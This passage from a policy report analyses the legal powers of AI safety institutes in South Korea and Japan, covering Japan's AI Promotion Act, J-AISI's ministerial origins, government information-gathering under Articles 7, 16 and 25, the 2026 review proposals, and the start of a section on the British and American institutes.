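The BSA also warns that if any assessed risk that later materialises counts as a reportable accident, companies might assess fewer risks. Article 32 would forbid that, but the ministry would need enough technical knowledge to notice which risks were missing. The institute's specialists could be most useful to the ministry here, even without powers of their own.

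Both sides may be partly right. The draft notice would make detailed demands of companies willing to comply, but a company determined not to would face a small fine after a long process.

### Would any of the current proposals give the institute powers?

In April 2025, National Assembly member Hwang Jeong-a introduced a bill to postpone the act's enforcement for three years. The bill failed to win support in committee, and the ministry chose the grace period instead.

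In March 2026, two months after the act took effect, the ministry set up a group to review it. The group lets industry, academia and civil society formally discuss changes, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. The BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether training computation is still the right measure for Article 32, whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them, and which companies should bear those duties. The BSA asked the ministry not to finalise the notice until the group had finished.

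The National AI Strategy Committee had already asked the ministry to prepare amendments. It wanted the act to protect everyone affected by AI, not just its users, to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and organisations that use AI, and to improve the transparency rules. None of these requests, which committee member Sangchul Park describes in detail, concerns the institute or the minister's powers of investigation.

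Of the nine amendment bills from the summer of 2026, the bill on state designation of dangerous models is the most relevant to the institute. Ten members led by Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party introduced it on 3 August. They argue that the present act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for dealing with dangerous models or the cyberattacks they make possible.

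Such a law would create work for the institute, because somebody would have to test models to decide which to designate. But the bill, as Ahn describes it, gives the power to the state and mentions no role for the institute. The same is true of the June bill on limits for AI agents, which would also make companies manage the risks of connecting agents to outside systems. On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were before the National Assembly's science committee.

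On 30 September the ministry also announced a working group of officials and outside experts to prepare a national AI safety plan, according to Edaily's *'국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜' 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026) ("Work on 'national AI safety master plan' gathers pace"). The plan could bring the institute new projects and a larger budget, but it could not give the institute power over companies.

Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation: amending existing laws comes first"), reported that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation under which ministries should first try to solve a problem by amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law. They should also focus on clarifying companies' existing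 obligations rather than adding new ones.

As exceptions, the government will first consider a separate law for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act exempts, and may legislate quickly if misuse of AI endangers people's lives or rights and existing law cannot deal with it. The framework guides ministries in preparing their bills, and the committee will check whether they follow it. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* ("Framework for AI legislation puts the Basic Act first"), says the framework is meant to give the whole government a consistent direction.

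This makes an amendment to the AI Basic Act the institute's most likely route to any new power. The preference for clarifying existing obligations may count against a new duty to give the institute access to models, but an amendment letting it read the reports developers already owe the minister would add almost nothing to their burden. A separate security law could also affect the institute, depending on which systems lawmakers chose to cover. A military targeting system clearly belongs under such a law, but a commercial model that criminals could use to attack the electricity grid might fall under either law.

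None of the bills and plans described here would let the institute itself demand a document from a developer.

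## Does Japan's AI Promotion Act provide for its AI Safety Institute?

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not create, name or authorise J-AISI. The institute therefore has no functions under the act and no power to obtain information. Ministries founded J-AISI in February 2024 and set its tasks, and the Cabinet now also steers it through the AI Basic Plan. Its legal position may change, because a government working group proposed in November 2026 to put a larger role for J-AISI into law.

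### The body the act does create

The Japanese government's English translation of the act does not mention J-AISI or its host agency, even under another name. The act has 28 articles in four chapters. The first ten articles set out its purpose, a definition of AI-related technology, basic principles, and the responsibilities of the state, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens. Articles 11 to 17 describe measures for the state to take, from shared computing facilities to education. Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, and Articles 19 to 28 set up the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters. Four supplementary articles cover starting dates, a future review and changes to other laws.

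The headquarters is the only body the act creates. Under Article 20, it drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes the plan's implementation, proposes important measures and coordinates the ministries' work. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the Minister for AI Strategy are deputies, and all the other ministers are members. A committee of ministers can set the direction of AI policy, but it needs another body to test AI models.

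Article 26 assigns the headquarters' administrative work to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries. The Cabinet Office opened an AI Policy Promotion Office for this purpose in August 2025, according to J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The act's supplementary provisions add AI policy to the Cabinet Office's duties under its founding statute, but they make no similar change to the law that governs J-AISI's host.

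### Work that J-AISI could do under the act

Four articles cover the kind of work that an AI safety institute does. Each gives the duty to the government.

| Article | Duty | Who holds it | Where J-AISI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Issue guidelines on appropriate AI development and use | National government | Technical guides on testing |
| 16 | Study AI trends and cases of harm, and advise on them | National government | Technical support for the studies |
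| 17 | Promote international cooperation and help form international norms | National government | Joint testing with institutes abroad |
| 18 | Adopt an AI Basic Plan | Government: the headquarters drafts it and the Prime Minister takes it to the Cabinet | Projects that the plan assigns to it |

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which hosts J-AISI, is an incorporated administrative agency, a public corporation legally separate from the ministries. Article 25 of the act lists such agencies separately from government departments. The duties in Articles 13, 16 and 17 therefore probably do not apply to J-AISI itself, though the state can ask for its help.

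The government has mostly used its own offices for this work. The headquarters, not J-AISI, adopted the guideline under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. J-AISI's two best-known guides cover what to evaluate in an AI system and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Both date from 2024, before the act existed, so they cannot have been based on it.

The Cabinet Office at first planned to carry out all the Article 16 studies itself. *今後のAI政策の進め方* ("Next steps in AI policy"), issued soon after the act passed, listed four: how major industries use AI, what leading developers do about safety, new technology, and cases where AI has harmed people's rights. It mentioned AI safety institutes only under international cooperation.

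By April 2026 the Cabinet Office wanted J-AISI to support the Article 16 studies as well. Its *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) ("Directions for strengthening AISI, draft") suggests that the institute could give technical advice on deepfakes, breaches of intellectual property rights, and biased AI in schools and recruitment. The state would still be responsible for the studies.

Article 17, on international cooperation, is the part of the act that most closely matches J-AISI's existing work. The institute belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and has led the members' joint testing. But it joined the network in 2024, before Article 17 existed, so its authority to do this work does not come from that article.

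Two other provisions might cover the institute. Under Article 6, universities, research corporations and other bodies that research and develop AI should endeavour to do so actively and to share their results. J-AISI could count as such a body when it builds testing tools, but it would then have the same loose duty as any university laboratory. Under Article 10, the state must take the financial measures that its AI policies need. This could justify spending on J-AISI, though less explicitly than Article 12 of South Korea's Act does for the Korean AISI.

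### The ministries' institute

J-AISI began in December 2023, when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council to prepare an institute. It opened two months later. According to the factsheet, ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded it jointly. J-AISI's July 2026 overview confirms that its secretariat is in IPA.

The five organisations are IPA and four research institutes: NICT for communications technology, RIKEN for the natural sciences, AIST for industrial technology and NII for informatics. The Cabinet Office lists 13 government bodies as partners, but the two counts agree if the National Security Secretariat, the national cybersecurity centre and the police agency are excluded. Officials from the ministries meet to discuss the institute's work. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency formally supervise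 it.

The founders gave J-AISI three tasks: research on safety evaluation and its standards, work on evaluation methods, and cooperation with similar bodies abroad. These resemble the tasks in South Korea's Article 12, but the Japanese ministries can rewrite their list whenever they agree to.

J-AISI does not regulate. Its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, included this disclaimer on the title page of a July 2024 lecture about AI regulation, explaining that he was offering general information as an "information hub". He described the institute's role as supporting the government, collecting the latest information from industry and universities, and working with foreign institutes. Its scope was to remain flexible so that it could follow developments in Japan and abroad.

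### How far does IPA's own law reach?

IPA itself has a legal basis in its governing law, the 1970 Act on Facilitation of Information Processing. Because J-AISI operates inside IPA, its work has to fit within the tasks that IPA may carry out.

Testing AI software fits the subject of that law well. The AI Promotion Act even defines AI-related technology partly in terms of "information processing systems". Some of J-AISI's newer work is further from the usual business of an information technology agency. It includes helping to prevent threats to national security and studying the safety of robots that work beside people. The Cabinet Office planned to commission the robot research from AIST, which has more experience with machines.

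J-AISI also depends on IPA for ordinary administration. When the government wanted the institute to offer higher and more flexible salaries, METI and IPA had to adjust IPA's pay scales and internal rules, according to the Cabinet Office's early 2026 paper *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* ("Response to the proposals of the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee").

The Korean AISI depends on ETRI in much the same way, but Article 12 of the AI Basic Act also provides for it. If IPA stopped hosting J-AISI at METI's request, a later government would have no equivalent article to help it revive the institute.

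The lack of a statute also affects the institute's independence. The Cabinet Office calls J-AISI a public third-party body that examines AI safety from an expert and neutral position. The AI Promotion Act has no provisions to protect that neutrality, such as rules on appointing or dismissing the director or handling conflicts of interest. According to the Cabinet Office, the director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive and the group chief data officer at SOMPO Holdings, a large insurance group. An outside career can be useful to a technical institute, and IPA's general rules may deal with any conflict, but a statute could set clear, public limits.

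### Why did the drafters leave it out?

The drafters knew about the institute. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the 4 February 2025 meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), record Murakami as acting chair of the study group that examined whether Japan needed an AI law. The group and the AI Strategy Council issued their joint interim report the same day.

The official summary of that report, *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025) ("Interim report: summary"), recommends a stronger central command for AI policy, which became the headquarters, and a national strategy, which became the AI Basic Plan. It also recommends that the state issue guidelines (now Article 13), that it gather information, investigate problems and advise businesses (Article 16), and that businesses cooperate (Article 7).

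An early Cabinet Office outline of the bill likewise describes a law that sets principles and responsibilities, requires a basic plan and establishes the headquarters. The drafters concentrated on what the state should do and who should coordinate it, and did not specify which agency would do the technical work.

The resolutions that Diet committees attached to the bill do not name J-AISI either. They contain requests to the government for when it applies the act. The House of Representatives Cabinet Committee made 15 requests in April 2025, and the House of Councillors Cabinet Committee made 20 that May.

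Several requests nevertheless concern the institute's field. Both committees wanted more research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human values and intentions. The upper house committee also asked for a system to detect AI accidents, or signs of them, quickly. Both committees evidently looked to the headquarters for technical expertise, since they asked, among other things, for it to have a panel of expert advisers and to recruit AI specialists from the private sector.

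It is not clear why the Act leaves out J-AISI, but most likely the drafters saw no need to mention it. The institute was already operating, and the government could give it tasks without legislation. A law in the style of a basic act also tends to leave such detail to other laws.

The government may also have left J-AISI out of the bill to avoid the question of which body should control it. The Cabinet Office prepared the bill, but METI and the Digital Agency supervised the institute, and the government was still discussing who should control it a year later. This explanation is more speculative, because a dispute between ministries would not necessarily leave a public record.

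### What the AI Basic Plan says about J-AISI

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. When the headquarters met on 19 December, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that J-AISI be drastically strengthened, with the aim of making its staff as large as that of its British counterpart. She also asked for a fuller version of the plan by the following summer.

*人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* ("Towards a revision of the AI Basic Plan"), the Cabinet Office's discussion paper of April 2026, lists strengthening J-AISI as one of six themes in the revision. The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July (MLex, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*, 2026). One of the four sections on government measures in the English version is titled "Leading AI Governance" (Cabinet Office, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, 2026).

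The Cabinet Office's overview of the draft plan lists strengthening J-AISI under that heading, alongside cooperation with South-East Asian and other developing countries and an early AI summit in Japan. The overview separately includes a commitment to a "proactive and constant" review of Japan's rules, including the AI Promotion Act.

The Cabinet Office's April paper describes more fully what a stronger institute would do. It proposes three missions:

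- to be a centre of information on AI safety, so that good and trustworthy AI products spread
- to support innovation and competitiveness through international standards
- to help prevent AI from endangering lives, property or national security.

Two of the three missions promote AI as much as they control its risks. Under the paper, J-AISI's overall purpose is to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Reliable tests can serve that purpose, since customers may be more willing to buy a product that has passed one. But an institute with this aim might hesitate to publish a test result that would damage a Japanese company.

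The most important change in the April paper concerns testing. According to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI had until then built no evaluation tools and carried out no evaluations itself, relying on others for this work. For example, NII produced data for making Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI shared it with other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and others built an automatic testing tool under contract, and J-AISI published that as its own too.

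The Cabinet Office now wants the institute to have its own testing facilities and to evaluate advanced models for dangerous misuse. The roadmap starts with building a test environment and, within about three years, moves to assessing whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. J-AISI would also help design a certification scheme for AI products. None of these changes required an amendment to the AI Promotion Act.

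But the roadmap does not give J-AISI a right to test anyone's model. Under the April paper, J-AISI would evaluate new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it, and those companies would still decide what to share. The American developer Anthropic signed such an agreement in October 2025.

### A cabinet plan or a statute?

A plan's main advantage is that the government can revise it quickly. Under Article 18, the government can change the plan by the same route it used to adopt it, without a vote in the Diet. It published a draft revision about six months after adopting the first plan, partly because new models had increased the risk of cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of these models.

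A cabinet decision also has influence across the government. If METI alone had announced a stronger J-AISI, other ministries could have treated it as METI's project. Instead, all the ministers approved the plan, and all of them belong to the headquarters that promotes its implementation. This helps J-AISI because it needs seconded staff and data from many departments.

A plan lasts only as long as the government wants it to. Article 18 requires the government to have an AI Basic Plan, but it does not require the plan to mention J-AISI. If a future Cabinet preferred to buy safety tests from private companies, it could leave the institute out of the next plan, METI could stop funding it, and IPA could move its staff to other work. The Diet could object when it examined the budget, but none of these changes would require it to repeal a law.

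A statute could prevent this only if it required the minister to maintain the institute. South Korea's Act provides only that the minister "may" operate one.

An act could also require the state research institutes to cooperate with J-AISI or give J-AISI a formal role in coordinating them. The Cabinet Office complained that J-AISI had failed to become the institutes' "command tower" on AI safety and only used their results under partnership agreements. A cabinet plan can press the institutes to work with J-AISI, since ministries oversee most of them, but it leaves the terms to negotiation.

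However, the Cabinet Office blamed J-AISI's limited activities on a lack of staff and money, not the lack of a statute. A statute would not by itself provide staff or money, and it might even slow the institute down if it defined the institute's tasks too narrowly. For instance, a list of tasks written in early 2024 might well have left out AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for their users. A list as general as South Korea's would avoid this problem.

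The two approaches can be combined. An act could guarantee the institute's existence, independence and supervision, and leave its projects to the AI Basic Plan. The government already does this for the headquarters, which the AI Promotion Act established and whose programme changes with each plan.

### Who should supervise J-AISI?

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) made the first proposal that would require legislation. On 19 December 2025, the day of Takaichi's order, the party's AI and web3 subcommittee published an emergency proposal on the institute. The subcommittee wanted the world's AI developers to commission J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release. It also called for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, and for regular operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI.

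The Cabinet Office noted in April that joint supervision would require a change in the law. This is probably the law that governs IPA, since the institute operates inside that agency. The Cabinet Office planned to study joint supervision, along with stable funding, by the end of the spring.

The existing arrangement makes funding J-AISI awkward. To pay for the institute's expansion, the Cabinet Office had to transfer money from a supplementary budget to METI in January 2026, and METI then had to pass it to IPA, according to the Cabinet Office's earlier paper. Joint supervision could give the Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy, direct and lasting responsibility for the institute's budget.

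Such an amendment would strengthen J-AISI's position inside government but would not give it any power over companies. It would not require changing the AI Promotion Act.

### The review clause and the proposals of November 2026

Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The article sets no deadline, so a government satisfied with the act could have waited for years, although both Diet committees had asked for constant review.

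A Cabinet Office working group reviewing the act first met on 28 October 2026, less than seventeen months after the act was promulgated. Its members worried about powerful AI that criminals could misuse or that could behave unexpectedly, and some thought the act's voluntary system for gathering information no longer worked well enough, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* ("AI Act review considers safety duties and orders backed by penalties for powerful AI"). On 9 November, Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would revise its AI rules, including the act.

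The working group discussed J-AISI's role on 11 November. A week later it received an outline of its conclusions, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun described in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) ("Outline for AI Act review limits penalties to failures to report or obey orders"). The outline lists five matters to put into law:

- a duty on providers of certain AI services to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the state to require reports
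- powers for the state to recommend or order safety measures
- penalties for failing to report or to obey an order
- a larger role for J-AISI.

The fifth item was new, since the draft officials had presented on 11 November covered only companies' duties and the state's powers.

The rules would apply to providers of AI powerful enough to play a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a terrorist attack with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. They would cover foreign companies if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. Penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company that neglected safety could be penalized if it then refused to report or to comply with the state's demands, but not for the neglect alone. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover other AI risks.

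The outline does not explain what J-AISI's larger role would be, but one possibility is measuring what models can do. The outline's definition of the companies concerned has no numerical threshold for performance, and at the first meeting a member argued that computation alone would be a poor measure, because developers will need less and less of it to reach the same abilities. If the law depends on those abilities, somebody must measure them, and J-AISI is an obvious candidate. The task would give it a function in enforcement without making it a regulator.

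The companies that advised the group wanted different things from such a law. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced models. It also wanted one evaluation of a model to count in several countries, which would make it important for J-AISI's methods to match those of foreign institutes. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose duties before a service is released. If lawmakers followed Google's advice, the law could provide for J-AISI but still leave it dependent on companies' consent to test models before release.

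SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to limit reports to the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. The outline states that powerful models involve many such secrets and that their handling will be considered. It does not specify whether J-AISI would receive companies' reports.

The outline gives no date for a bill.

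## What information can Japan's government obtain under the AI Promotion Act?

Japan's government can ask anyone for information under the AI Promotion Act, but it cannot punish a company that refuses. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, Article 16 directs the state to study AI and the harm it causes, and Article 25 lets the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters request materials. None of the act's 28 articles sets a penalty or lets officials enter a company's offices or order it to hand over a document.

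### Article 7: cooperation with what?

Under Article 7, businesses must endeavour to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The duty to cooperate is firmer for businesses than for anyone else. In the Japanese text, research institutes and citizens need only endeavour (*tsutomeru*) to cooperate.

The drafters deliberately chose the stronger wording. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office wrote explanatory notes on the draft bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. It argued that the act should expressly demand businesses' cooperation because they link research to everyday life. This reasoning is about spreading the use of AI, and the notes on Article 7 do not mention test results or any other documents that a company might have to disclose.

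Two commentaries misstate businesses' duty to cooperate with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", but that is the act's wording for citizens and research institutes. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* overstates the duty by saying that businesses must "comply with" any policies the government creates. Cooperation is a looser requirement than compliance, since a company that answers half the questions in a government survey has arguably cooperated.

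These measures are the ones the national government carries out under Article 4, which makes it responsible for policies to promote AI research and use. A study under Article 16 is probably one of them. But Article 7 does not specify what a company must provide, by when, or who decides whether it has done enough, so it would be hard to show that a company had breached the article.

The duty covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, and even companies whose staff only use generative AI at work, according to One Asia Lawyers (2026), in *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI law"). The act has no clause on companies abroad, but the responsible minister told the House of Representatives in April 2025 that it covers foreign companies that do business with people in Japan. The House's Cabinet Committee noted that month that many of the generative AI services used in Japan are foreign.

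### Article 16: studies that nobody has to answer

Article 16 requires the national government to collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad and to analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. Based on the results, it is to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or take other necessary measures. One Asia Lawyers points out that the article uses "is to" rather than "may", so a government that never gave guidance would be neglecting a duty.

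Article 16 does not require companies to answer the government's questions. The drafting notes describe fairly modest work: questionnaires on how businesses and public bodies develop and use AI, inquiries into harmful incidents, public warnings, and reviews of existing rules.

Article 16 lets the government ask questions purely for research, whereas South Korea's minister needs a suspected or reported breach before demanding data. But this research would depend on developers being willing to help.

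The part of Article 16 on harm applies only after someone's rights have been harmed. If a model could help criminals shut down a power grid but nobody has yet used it that way, the government would have to study it under the broader category of trends and other research.

Committees of both houses of the Diet asked the government to protect trade secrets when it surveys or advises companies, and not to demand excessive disclosure, according to One Asia Lawyers. A developer that wanted to keep its test results private could cite these requests, though they do not bind companies or give them rights.

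Both committees also wanted any domestic reporting duty to use the reports that companies already publish on an OECD website under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Developers describe in these reports how they follow the initiative's code of conduct. Twenty-four organisations had submitted one by December 2025. The government can get information from the reports without making a legal demand, but companies choose whether to submit them.

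### Article 25: requests inside and outside government

The headquarters may request materials, opinions and explanations from government departments, local governments and public corporations under Article 25(1). It may also ask anyone else for cooperation under Article 25(2) if it finds this "particularly necessary".

The Japanese text uses *motomeru* ("request" or "demand") for public bodies and the weaker *irai suru* ("ask") for everyone else. Only the first paragraph, which covers public bodies, mentions materials. According to the drafting notes, the Cabinet Office expected to use the second paragraph for purposes such as hearings with outside experts. The notes cite nearly identical clauses in Japan's basic acts on intellectual property and ocean policy, so the drafters were following a standard model rather than devising a way to question AI developers.

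The notes also cite the headquarters' authority to request materials as a reason for establishing it by law. The drafters evidently thought a statute would help the headquarters obtain information from other parts of government, but they did not give it similar authority over companies.

Article 25 sets no penalty for public bodies that don't answer either, but they still have reason to. The ministers who make up the headquarters run the government departments and supervise most of the public corporations that the headquarters might ask.

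### Can J-AISI ask on the government's behalf?

The headquarters can request J-AISI's findings through its host, IPA, because the first paragraph of Article 25 covers IPA. The drafting notes list IPA as an example of a body the headquarters might ask. The act gives IPA no similar right to request materials from companies.

This could lead companies to share less with J-AISI. Suppose a developer gives J-AISI a confidential test report under a cooperation agreement, and the headquarters then requests the report from IPA. The agreement might forbid IPA to pass it on, but the act does not address such a conflict.

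J-AISI could probably collect information for the government under Article 16. Sending out a questionnaire requires no special legal power, so the state can ask another body to do it. J-AISI has itself used a contractor for similar work, with the security company NRI SecureTechnologies reviewing literature and conducting interviews for J-AISI's October 2025 report on the specific effects of AI safety problems.

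Article 16, however, assigns the task of giving guidance to the national government. The act also has no equivalent of Article 39 of South Korea's act, on entrusting a minister's tasks to other bodies. J-AISI could draft the technical parts of the guidance, but it would be safer for the Cabinet Office to issue it.

A company's duty to cooperate may depend on which body requests the information. Article 7 covers the national government's measures, and IPA, which houses J-AISI, is legally separate from the state. If J-AISI requested a developer's data for its own research, the developer would probably have no duty to help. If the Cabinet Office opened a study under Article 16 and announced that J-AISI would collect the answers, Article 7 would probably apply, though without a penalty.

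J-AISI also has some influence over what the government studies. Its director, Akiko Murakami, sits on the government's expert panel on AI strategy, as the minutes of the panel's April 2026 meeting show. According to a Cabinet Office paper on next steps, the panel's discussions will help determine which further studies the government carries out under Article 16.

### The first studies under Article 16

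The Cabinet Office started its first two studies before the headquarters existed and presented the results in September 2025. Its summary, which does not mention J-AISI, covers sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) and the use of AI in recruitment and staff appraisal.

For the deepfake study, officials examined about 50 web apps that reportedly could make sexual deepfakes. Only a few still could, because cloud companies had cut off the others or told them to disable the function. Downloadable software was a bigger problem. Officials found at least 10,000 programs for generating images or videos. Some could produce sexual deepfakes, and with online instructions even schoolchildren could use them.

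Much of this evidence was already public or came from willing sources. A non-profit group that helps victims told officials that the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. But people mostly share the images in closed online communities, and the Cabinet Office acknowledged that it probably could not see the full extent of the problem.

The recruitment study relied on interviews with several leading developers of AI systems for personnel work and several companies that used them. The developers described measures to ensure fairness and transparency, and the user companies said people made the final decisions. The Cabinet Office found no major problems but warned that some newer systems for AI job interviews might not adequately address fairness.

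Voluntary interviews are poorly suited to finding such systems. Companies have good reason to talk to officials if they have tested their products for bias, and to decline if they have not. The study could show how careful developers work, but it could not establish how many developers were careless.

The Cabinet Office also planned further studies. The one on developers' safety measures is closest to J-AISI's work and would require more sensitive information than the first two studies. According to One Asia Lawyers, the AI Basic Plan of July 2026 commits the government to using Article 16 more nimbly.

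### Did the government invoke the act over Grok?

In January 2026, users of the social media platform X were making sexualised images of real people with xAI's AI service Grok. The Cabinet Office asked X to address the problem and report how it planned to do so, according to Bernama's *Japan calls on X to take measures against AI-generated sexualised images* (2026). Officials also sent X written questions about how it prevented AI images from violating people's privacy and likeness rights, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

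On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that X had not yet responded. She said the government would promptly examine every option, including legal ones, if the situation did not improve (Kaneko, 2026, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*).

The government had not yet used the act to give X guidance, but Bernama reported that the government might do so if it saw no improvement. The request for a plan resembles the work on harmful cases in Article 16, but neither Bernama nor Kaneko links it to a particular article or mentions J-AISI. These reports suggest that the Cabinet Office handled the case itself, with possible guidance under the act as a threat.

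Two days before Onoda spoke, xAI announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Japan's request may have contributed, but Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain and Canada were continuing their investigations, so the change is weak evidence of the strength of Japan's law. X's failure to answer by 16 January is better evidence, because the company has tens of millions of users in Japan and the subject was already a public scandal.

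The government had made a similar request to OpenAI in 2025, when the company's video generator, Sora, produced clips that closely resembled Japanese anime. In both cases officials asked a company to change a product that was already in use, so neither case shows whether a developer would hand over safety evaluations before a release.

### Can a refusal still be costly?

Some lawyers argue that the lack of penalties makes the act look weaker than it is. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) notes that the authorities may issue guidance or recommendations to a company that fails to cooperate. Japanese officials have long relied on administrative guidance, which means asking a company to do something they have chosen not to order or have no power to order. Companies often comply because they will need the ministry's goodwill later.

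The strength of this pressure depends on the company's relationship with the agency. A bank has strong reasons to satisfy the agency that supervises it, but AI developers do not need a licence from the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office would have more influence over a Japanese developer that wants government contracts or subsidies than over an American one that sells its model online. However, Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat anyone unfavourably for not following guidance, so the Cabinet Office could not lawfully withhold contracts or subsidies as a punishment.

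Publicly naming companies could be more effective. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese news reports that the government would probably be able to do this in serious cases, and argues that the damage to their reputations could be a powerful deterrent. The act does not mention naming companies, and Oh-Ebashi found no formal mechanism for it in 2025. The government might rely on Article 16, under which it provides information and takes "other necessary measures". A company could object that publishing its name to punish a refusal is unfavourable treatment that the Administrative Procedure Act forbids.

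Publicity also works better for some kinds of information than for others. Customers would care that an app had produced sexual images of children, but they might care much less that its developer had declined to send the Cabinet Office a technical report, especially if the developer said it was protecting trade secrets.

Other laws give the government stronger powers on particular subjects. The Cabinet Office's summary describes the AI Promotion Act as adding to the criminal code and laws on specific industries, and Oh-Ebashi lists privacy, copyright and consumer protection laws that already apply to AI. Under the privacy law, for example, the Personal Information Protection Commission can require a business to report on how it handles personal data, and refusing is an offence. But the commission could not use this power to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

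Companies may also cooperate because they fear stricter legislation. Article 10 directs the government to take any legislative measures its AI policies need, which White & Case interprets as an opening for more specific regulation. The Diet committees also asked the government to consider regulation if new risks proved too difficult to handle under existing laws and guidelines. The threat became more credible in November 2026, when the working group reviewing the act proposed compulsory reporting, although the proposal also suggests that voluntary cooperation has not been enough.

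These pressures are probably strongest when a company does a lot of business in Japan and its product has visibly hurt people. They are weakest for the information an AI safety institute most wants: a foreign developer's unpublished evidence about dangers that have not yet caused harm.

### An example: a developer keeps its evaluation results

A hypothetical American developer with an office in Tokyo is about to release a frontier model. The company has tested how well the model can break into computer networks but will not share the results. Several bodies could ask for them.

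| Who asks | Legal basis | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| J-AISI, for its own research | None in the act | No breach of the act, though a cooperation agreement might provide otherwise |
| Cabinet Office, for a study of developers' safety measures | Article 16, with the duty to cooperate in Article 7 | Possible breach of Article 7; guidance may follow, but no penalty |
| Strategic Headquarters | Article 25, second paragraph | No penalty |
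| Strategic Headquarters, asking IPA instead | Article 25, first paragraph | IPA can provide only what J-AISI already has |

The Cabinet Office's request has the best legal support, but the developer could comply in part instead of refusing. It could send a two-page summary with its published Hiroshima report, explain that the full results would help hackers, and point out that the Diet committees opposed excessive disclosure. Officials would struggle to show that the developer had failed to cooperate.

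The Cabinet Office could still give the developer guidance, such as advice to delay the release until outside experts had checked its safeguards. But under Article 16, the government bases its guidance on the results of its studies, and without the test data it would have little evidence. Officials could look for evidence elsewhere, such as from a foreign safety institute that had tested the model, if the institute's agreement with the developer allowed it to share its findings.

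The developer could lawfully release the model on schedule. J-AISI or a contractor could then test the public version, and the Cabinet Office could base its guidance on the results, but by then criminals could also be using the model.

If the Diet turned the working group's November 2026 outline into law, the developer could face a penalty for refusing to report. The wording of the bill would determine whether the report had to include full test results.

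## How were the British and American institutes created without a law of their own?

The British and American governments created their institutes by announcement and put them inside existing organisations. The British institute started as a team in a government department, and the American one as an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the US Commerce Department. Neither Parliament nor Congress passed a law to set them up. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and changed their priorities, again without legislation.

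### From taskforce to institute in Britain

In April 2023, Britain set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, modelling it on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to make a promise, not backed by law, to let the taskforce test their models before release.

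The UK government turned the taskforce into the institute through the founding paper of November 2023. This was a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament and which takes effect without a vote. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on, and its researchers became the core of the new body. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, remained with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

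The paper described the institute as permanent and promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade. But the promise depended on the institute showing that it still needed the money. The promise also could not bind a later government, and Parliament votes on departments' spending every year.

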